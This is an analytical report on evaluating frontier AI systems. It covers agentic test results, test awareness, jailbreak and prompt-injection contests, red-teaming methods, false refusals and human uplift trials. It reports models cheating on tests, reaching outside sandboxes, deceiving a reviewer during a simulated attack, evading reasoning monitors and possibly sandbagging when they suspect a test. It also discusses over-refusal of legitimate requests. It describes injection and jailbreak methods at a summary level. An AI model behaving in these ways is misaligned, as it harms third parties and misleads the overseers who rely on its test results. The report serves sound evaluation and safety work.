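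| Test | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% |
| OpenAI: cases in which the model went beyond permitted targets | GPT-6 Astra, 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% |
| OpenAI: out of bounds in the honeypot test | GPT-6 Cyber, 0.07% | GPT-5.6 Cyber, 5.51% |
| Anthropic: scenarios in which the model reached outside the sandbox | Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | Mythos 5, 39% |

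The two results for Astra are compatible because the situations differ. OpenAI modelled its evaluation on a known incident, and a company that has just had such an incident will try hard to prevent a repeat. An improvement on that test doesn't show that the model has become more careful in general. AISI also used information from earlier incidents, and it calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem.

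AISI's result matters to both auditors. For misuse, it shows that the model can carry out a complete attack, including deceiving a human reviewer, without step-by-step instructions. A malicious user who got past the safeguards could use those skills. For the deployer, it shows that an agent may attack a third party's software while working on a legitimate task. An agent that did so in 29.2 per cent of runs would have an 82 per cent chance of doing it at least once in five independent runs. Here pass@k measures the deployer's risk, because a single violation is enough to cause harm.

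That percentage doesn't apply to the bank's assistant, which answers questions about fees and has no security exercise to solve. It also doesn't show how often Astra would attack with its classifiers on. But the behaviour also occurs outside simulations. In another test, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Models also break the rules of the tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used forbidden actions or shortcuts in AISI's cyber tests. Mythos Preview did so in 7.8 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4 in up to 14.1 per cent. Undetected cheating would make a model look more capable than it is, so AISI reads the transcripts by hand. Someone auditing an application could use the same transcripts as evidence of how the model behaves when its task is hard.

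### From the model's score to the application

A bank that reads all these results still doesn't know how its assistant will behave. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other adds software that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system is clearly safer, but no test of the model alone could show the difference.

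Vishwarupe and colleagues express this as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *B* is behaviour, *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding (instructions, memory, tools and interface) and *C* is the context (users, task and oversight). An evaluation that varies only *M* can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

This argument weakens model tests much more as evidence about applications than as evidence about misuse. The bank needs to know *B* for one particular *S* and *C*. An auditor of dangerous capabilities wants to know the worst *B* that any scaffolding could produce, so she can test one strong set-up instead of many weaker ones. But she can't be sure she has found the strongest, because AISI found that performance on its ranges was still improving at 100 million tokens.

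Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders examine 16 existing benchmarks, 11 at first and five later, for eight features of real interaction. None scored whether a model helps its user check an answer, for example by stating its assumptions or signalling doubt. Only a few measured whether a model asks for missing information, and those that dealt with longer interactions mostly covered different features. The coders graded strictly, so some benchmarks may touch on these features without getting credit. The results also don't show that models do badly on the features the benchmarks leave out.

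The researchers then compared three frontier models in four set-ups, from a plain chatbot to one explicitly told to help the user verify its answers. Those instructions raised one model's score on this measure to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The sample was small, with 180 transcripts across 12 combinations of model and set-up. But if the result holds up, a deployer can't assume that instructions that work with one model will work with its replacement.

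### When a model recognises a test

All these results assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in use, which is becoming less safe to assume. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. It acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the main limitation of the simulated supply-chain attacks was that the model may have known they were simulated.

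A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens some results more than others. A model that takes over a hardened network has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised that the network was fake. If it fails, it may have held back on purpose. A low rate of forbidden actions may mean only that the model behaves well when it suspects that it is being watched. AISI's 29.2 per cent could be too high or too low, because a model that recognises a simulation may also attack more freely, since nobody can get hurt.

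Measures of test awareness are incomplete. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI counts cases where the model's written reasoning mentions how it will be graded or monitored. But a model can take this into account without writing it down, and OpenAI found that in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning. If a future model mentions tests less often, an auditor can't tell from this count whether it suspects it is being tested less often or just writes down its suspicions less often.

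Anthropic supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from its own staff's use, outside testing and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. For a deployer, transcripts of real work are the most useful, because the model is less likely to mistake them for a test. The bank could collect some before launch by letting a few employees use the assistant for their own accounts. An auditor of catastrophic misuse can't wait for real attempts to build a weapon, and simulated attempts are the tests a model is most likely to detect.

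## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming

A model that detects signs of a test can hide its skills, but if a red team gets forbidden help out of it, its safeguards have failed whether or not it detected those signs. The developer of the hypothetical bank's model needs red-teaming to learn whether a malicious user could jailbreak the model into helping with a weapon or an intrusion. The bank needs it mainly to learn whether a stranger could use prompt injection to make its assistant act against a customer's interests.

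### What an adversarial test measures

Red teams report their results in several ways:

- the share of attacks that succeed
- the time or money it takes to find an attack that works
- whether one jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, in which case researchers call it universal
- how much useful help the jailbroken model gives

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts. Participants could read the model's response and submit an attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked, and they made 67,634 submissions. The judges accepted 8,648 attacks, which is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions.

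The time and money needed to find a jailbreak are more informative for an auditor of misuse, because an attacker needs only one that works. But the time an expert takes can't be converted into an estimate for a novice, and automation can reduce the human time needed. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because making a weapon takes many steps. Someone with a narrow jailbreak may need a new one for each step, while a universal jailbreak works on a whole category of requests. Researchers define "universal" differently. The non-profit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026),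 a study of Anthropic's safeguards, testers looked for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. An attack that succeeded on seven of the eight would probably be universal by FAR.AI's standard but not by Anthropic's.

Usefulness is the hardest to judge. A jailbroken model may comply but give instructions that are wrong or that only a specialist could follow, so counting compliant answers can overstate the danger.

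### How long safeguards last against experts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

However, some systems became much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. Doing the same on the second took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

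The improvement was mostly in biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, puts the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can switch off any monitoring and train away refusals.

More capable models did not resist attacks much better. In AISI's data, scores on a difficult science benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. If that is right, an auditor can infer little about a new model's safeguards from its general capability.

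The 2026 results on cyberattacks are less encouraging than those on biology. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks that agents carry out. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. An auditor in that position cannot certify that the released version is safe.

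The next model, GPT-5.6, had similar problems. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Jailbreaking did not seem to lower the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

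Anthropic's best published result is for its classifiers. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works in two stages, so the classifier that uses more compute doesn't have to examine everything. Red-teamers found 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or about one in 200,000, and no jailbreak that met the eight-question standard. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it reported how hard the red-teamers tried, which is the minimum an outsider needs to judge such a claim.

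### What a failed search proves

One successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, but how much a failed search shows depends on how good the search was. FAR.AI's comparison of four models in July 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much better a skilled search is. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, wrote software to combine them, and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided combinations against each model.

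| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Suppose an auditor had tried only 100 random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 18 successes per thousand, the chance that all 100 would fail is 0.982<sup>100</sup>, or about 16 per cent, so she could easily have passed a model with hundreds of known holes. With ten expert-guided attacks, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, the chance of finding nothing is about 0.2 per cent. Ten good attempts would have told her much more than 100 poor ones. (The calculation treats the attacks as independent, which flatters both searches.)

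Even a systematic search can miss jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had found several in GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI had since acted on AISI's attacks, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-protected version. But FAR.AI also used only known techniques, while AISI's experts invent new ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* also cites a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound set by FAR.AI's search, and a different method could cost less.

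FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already block, but a model that passes is not necessarily secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents the comparison as a measure of attackers' costs, which is a better way to report a failed search than "no jailbreaks found". An auditor could also report the testers' skills, hours and access.

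It also helps to know whether successful attacks were becoming harder to find when testing stopped. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end. The participants had evidently not found all the attacks that would work, so even the most robust model would probably have failed more times in a longer contest.

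### Prompt injection against current agents

Most of the evidence about the bank's problem also comes from the contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger one, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules set for them. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the model, succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time on average, while indirect attacks, which are placed in material that the agent reads, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and indirect attacks 36.8 per cent. When the researchers turned some of the successful attacks into a benchmark, most models showed nearly every forbidden behaviour within ten queries.

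An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instruction does more damage if the user doesn't notice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. In one of their 41 scenarios, a user asks for urgent emails, and a message disguised as marketing makes the agent mark an important deadline notice as read and omit it from the summary. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

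Those rates come from unusually favourable conditions for the attacker. Participants saw the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real fraudster would have to guess or find out. However, participants could not adapt an attack over several turns with the same agent, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

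Newer figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. Testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent.

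These are not rates per attempt, so they can't be compared directly with the contest's 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to work, 2.3 per cent would correspond to about one success in 650 attacks, and 94.3 per cent to about one in six. The bank's choice of model makes a very large difference to this risk.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It says it pays for the public tests itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, but its model still came last on prompt injection.

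Even the best of these rates would be a problem for a bank, because a fraudster who finds a payment reference that works on one customer's assistant can send it to 100,000 others. It will probably work on many of them, since they all use the same application. The bank can greatly reduce the damage from a successful injection by limiting what the assistant may do, for example by not letting it display outside links or move money. A tracker that scores the model can't measure the effect of such limits, so the bank's auditor has to attack the finished assistant.

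### Failures that nobody provokes

Microsoft's red team takes this broader view, starting from the harm a product could do in its setting and working backwards to possible causes. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and draws on more than 80 operations, which had covered over 100 models and applications by October 2024.

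Some of the worst weaknesses had little to do with AI. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems through a specially prepared file. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. Attacking only the model would not have exposed this flaw, so an auditor of the bank's assistant also needs conventional security skills.

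The team also plays ordinary users who mean no harm. It has tested how a chatbot responds to someone who is grieving or thinking of self-harm. To look for gender bias, it asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without stating their sex. It repeated each request 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand to estimate how often the generator produced a stereotype.

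Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. They criticize most safety research for assuming an attacker and overlooking accidental failures. Their argument supports having red teams test ordinary use too. It doesn't apply to instructions for a weapon, because the attacker who extracts them is the person who would use them.

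The account doesn't establish what share of failures are ordinary ones. It describes harms such as biased or offensive content as pervasive, and reports that the team met them more often as Microsoft added AI to more products. But the yearly percentages are of operations that looked for safety or security problems, not of the problems they found. The team may have met these harms more often partly because it was looking for them more. The account also doesn't grade the failures by seriousness, which it describes as harder to do for offensive content than for a conventional security flaw.

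Bullwinkel and colleagues think the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, and they do not expect anyone to make a model impossible to break. This aim is sensible for fraud against the bank's customers, since a thief will give up if each success costs him more than he steals. It is less reassuring for catastrophic misuse. Someone who wants to kill many people is not looking for a profit, so expense and difficulty will stop him only if he lacks the money, time or skill to carry out the attack.

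### The cost of false refusals

Developers can make attacks harder by blocking more requests, but some of those requests will be legitimate. To a deployer, refusing a harmless question is an application-level error.

Suppose a classifier screens 10 million requests, of which one in 100,000 is malicious, and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the legitimate ones. Even if it catches all 100 malicious requests, it also blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones, so 99.8 per cent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. In general, if *r* is the malicious share of requests, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the malicious share of blocked requests is *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *r*)). When *r* is tiny, even a small *f* can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate.

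A developer that closed every account after one blocked request would therefore lose hundreds of innocent customers for each attacker. Repeated blocks are better evidence of an attack, but a biologist who studies dangerous viruses will also trigger the classifier repeatedly.

Anthropic's real classifiers have come to refuse fewer requests and need less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and needed 23.7 per cent more computing. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic and adds 3.5 per cent to the computing. At that refusal rate, the classifier in the example would block about 5,000 requests. At least 98 per cent of them would still be legitimate, but only a tenth as many people would be affected.

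An average over all traffic doesn't show who these people are. The bank's assistant would lose few conversations, because customers rarely ask it anything that resembles virology, but a hospital laboratory could lose many. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests requests near the boundary with 1,010 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless version. It scores each model from 0 to 100 on how much dangerous content the model gives and on how often it refuses the harmless versions.

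| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Developers have since replaced all four models, so the scores are useful only for the pattern. The two columns rank the models in opposite order, as one would expect if reducing risk increases over-refusal. An auditor who saw only one column would therefore give the best rating to either the model that over-refuses most or the one with the highest risk score. The size of the tradeoff varies, however. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 had a risk score less than 8 points higher and an over-refusal score more than 16 points lower. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public ranking based on this test, describes a low score on both as the ideal.

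In cybersecurity, developers block some legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a network to test it
- low-risk work of the same mixed kind, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign work, such as debugging or installing security updates

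It intends to block the first two groups entirely and much of the third. It accepts that it will also block some benign requests, but doesn't say how many. These fall within what it calls a safety margin, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An auditor checking for misuse would count these refusals as a success, but a firm that tests its clients' networks with their permission would find Fable 5 useless for much of its work.

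The conflict arises because the classifier can't tell from a request whether the user is authorized to make it. Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk work until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate. OpenAI already limits access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, in a similar way. Where access is restricted like this, an auditor has to examine how the developer approves customers as well as how the model responds to them. She should also report false refusals for each group of users, because a deployer can't change the safety margin and needs to know how often it will block legitimate requests before building a product.

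### Whether red-teaming is "security theater"

The most detailed criticism of red-teaming predates most of these results. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed the research literature and six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, what it should look for or what should follow from it. They concluded that offering it as an answer to every risk came close to security theater, visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

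Feffer and colleagues' evidence was strongest on the choice of risks. Organisers often asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping for variety. But some testers with limited time kept returning to whatever risk produced harmful answers most easily, so harder attacks could go untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to a full published set of 38,961 attacks. The researchers also cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming is not an audit, and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses.

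They proposed a list of questions for organisers. Before the exercise, for example, organisers should state which version they are testing, which weakness they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, organisers should state what the exercise cost, who will fix the problems and how the fixes will be checked.

Later work has partly addressed this. The prompt injection contest assigned a specific harmful action to each scenario and judged success by fixed rules, usually with a program that checked what the agent had done. FAR.AI and Gray Swan ran the same tests on competing models. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops benchmarks, is working towards a standard jailbreak test that covers every branch of its attack taxonomy and uses code that others can check and rerun.

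Developers can prepare for a reproducible test, which is a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues argue that fixed sets of attacks quickly become obsolete, and plan to update theirs every quarter with new contests. An auditor could use a fixed test to compare this year's model with last year's, and new attackers to check whether any improvement is real.

Disclosure has improved less, partly for good reason, since attackers can use published jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, which had worked on an open-weight model but on none of the closed ones. They gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI reports what it finds to the developers, who try to fix it and report back. AI Frontiers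 argues that researchers without such connections lack proper channels for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform on which researchers report security flaws to companies.

The questions Feffer and colleagues asked about consequences remain the least answered. Anyone can now look up how often prompt injection succeeded against an agent, but there is no common rule for which rate should stop a release. The unverified repair of GPT-5.5 is the kind of unresolved problem they warned about.

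### When a jailbreak matters

If someone gets a bank's assistant to write an obscene poem, it embarrasses the bank but endangers nobody. A jailbreak contributes to a catastrophe only if the model behind the safeguards can do something dangerous, which the capability tests in the previous section assess. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar point about small models, which often have too little knowledge of weapons to need testing for that risk. Some of these models can't even interpret the more elaborate jailbreaks.

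Less severe harms require less capability. Microsoft's team built an automated phone scam by jailbreaking a model into playing a scammer and connecting it to ordinary speech software. An auditor who ignored every jailbreak without catastrophic potential would miss this.

Developers are trying to turn such judgements into a scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published a first version of a rating system for cyber jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four questions:

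- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it unlock?
- How easily can someone put it to use?
- How easily can someone discover it?

The first score counts most because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what other tools offer can't be rated serious, whatever its other scores. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

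Anthropic's earlier draft uses almost the same four questions and illustrates the first with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. An old rating can therefore be wrong even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

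This way of scoring follows the idea of marginal risk from the theoretical debate, but it could let every developer excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to someone else's. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of two leading models for less than $300 each. If an attacker can get the same help from one of those models, a jailbreak of a third adds little, and its developer could rate it as minor. An auditor can avoid this by reporting two results, one measured against all available tools and one against the tools that would remain if every comparable model had working safeguards.

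Governments may act on a jailbreak before it has been rated. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down Claude Fable 5 because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks, and Anthropic later redeployed the model with a wider safety margin. A business whose product ran on Fable 5 would have lost service because of a misuse risk that its own auditor had no reason to examine.

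## Trials with human participants

Instructions from a jailbroken model lead to harm only if somebody can carry them out. Similarly, customers must understand a correct answer from the bank's assistant for it to help them. To find out what people achieve with an AI system, researchers can run a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to test drugs. They randomly assign people to work with or without the system and give everyone the same task. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the system's effect.

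Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If a company compared its keenest AI users with the rest of its staff, it might only be measuring differences in skill or enthusiasm. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly between groups, apart from chance variation, which statistical tests account for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) still advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and people, not about AI in general.

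Both auditors would learn things from a trial that they can't learn by testing the model alone, because the result depends partly on the user, who may ask the wrong question or miss a mistake in the answer. To measure uplift, an auditor of catastrophic misuse would give the comparison group the internet but no AI. The bank's auditor would check whether customers who use the assistant end up with the right fee.

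### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest public trial of AI help with this kind of laboratory work. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics (making a virus from its known genetic sequence). The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Participants had a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no protocol.

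All 153 participants first took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). This last P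 value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new causal claims.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. (The interval for the main result, which concerns the whole core sequence, also ends at 2.62 by coincidence.) The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step.

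Usage records suggest why the models' help was limited. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text can. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

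### What so few successes can exclude

Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded (5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the control group), too few to show that AI made no difference. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.79. The confidence interval makes a fivefold increase in success implausible, but it is consistent with AI having more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

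The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

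An auditor therefore has to decide before a trial how much uplift would change her decision. This trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 if her threshold is a fivefold increase, but it settles very little if her threshold is a doubling. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill at using them will improve.

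*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a smaller laboratory study, predicts that most such trials will be too small to reach conventional statistical significance. It recommends combining the numbers with qualitative observations and dividing the procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Segmenting would yield more data from each participant but make it harder to estimate how many people would complete the whole procedure.

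### Why other trials found larger effects

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, novices without it 5.1 per cent and experts without it 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the comparison with them less impressive.

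This effect was probably so much larger than the one in the laboratory because the tasks differed. Newer models can't be the reason, since both trials used models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Participants who have to answer a question can submit what a model wrote, and 80.5 per cent of the assisted novices got direct answers to key questions from the models. Participants who have to produce a dish of living cells can't submit a model's answer instead.

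The design was also weaker in some respects. Only 57 people took part, and the ten who did the written tasks alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. A few participants found some of the questions online. However, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a long virology design task, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, and the people without AI did about as well as those with it. If finding the right source is the hard part of a task, much of the uplift may disappear once people have the source.

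Several developers have run trials in which people write a plan for an attack but don't carry it out. One trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this trial found an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier trials of this kind for having only about 8 to 10 participants, so few that one talented person could noticeably change the result.

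Gupta and colleagues report a much larger study by Amazon, in which about 530 people with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group wrote plans without Amazon's unreleased model and then used the model to revise them, a second never had the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Amazon would call the uplift "material" only if the model improved at least one score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised an existing plan.

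Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem, updated its content filter and repeated the tests, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The standard is strict enough that it could miss a danger, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would not count as giving material uplift. An auditor who wants to avoid false reassurance would count material uplift on either task.

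| Trial | Participants | Task | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Leading models of mid-2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Anthropic | Small groups | Written plans | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2.53 and 1.70 times |
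| Gupta and colleagues | About 530 people with little training | Written plans | Unreleased Amazon model | Material uplift in one of four areas |

Planning trials may have reached different results partly because they tested different generations of models. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without models from the summer of 2023. AI made no significant difference there. Anthropic's trial two years later found an effect, but Amazon's found none in biology in 2026, so newer models do not always produce larger effects. The trials differed in their models, scoring and thresholds, and nobody has repeated one trial on successive generations of models.

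Trials with people matter less for cyberattacks, because the strongest models already took over AISI's simulated networks without human help. Researchers still run them. One interviewee in Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, was designing a trial with stand-in attackers and worried that its simulated networks were not realistic enough for the result to mean anything. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes a trial on the defenders' side, with developers who repair security flaws, and hypothesizes that AI makes them faster but their repairs less secure. The developers might not notice such an application-level error, since they are also expected to find the AI helpful.

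### Members of the public with a medical question

Medicine provides the clearest example of users failing to get the right answer from a model that can produce it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms, imagined being that patient, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the conditions they had considered.

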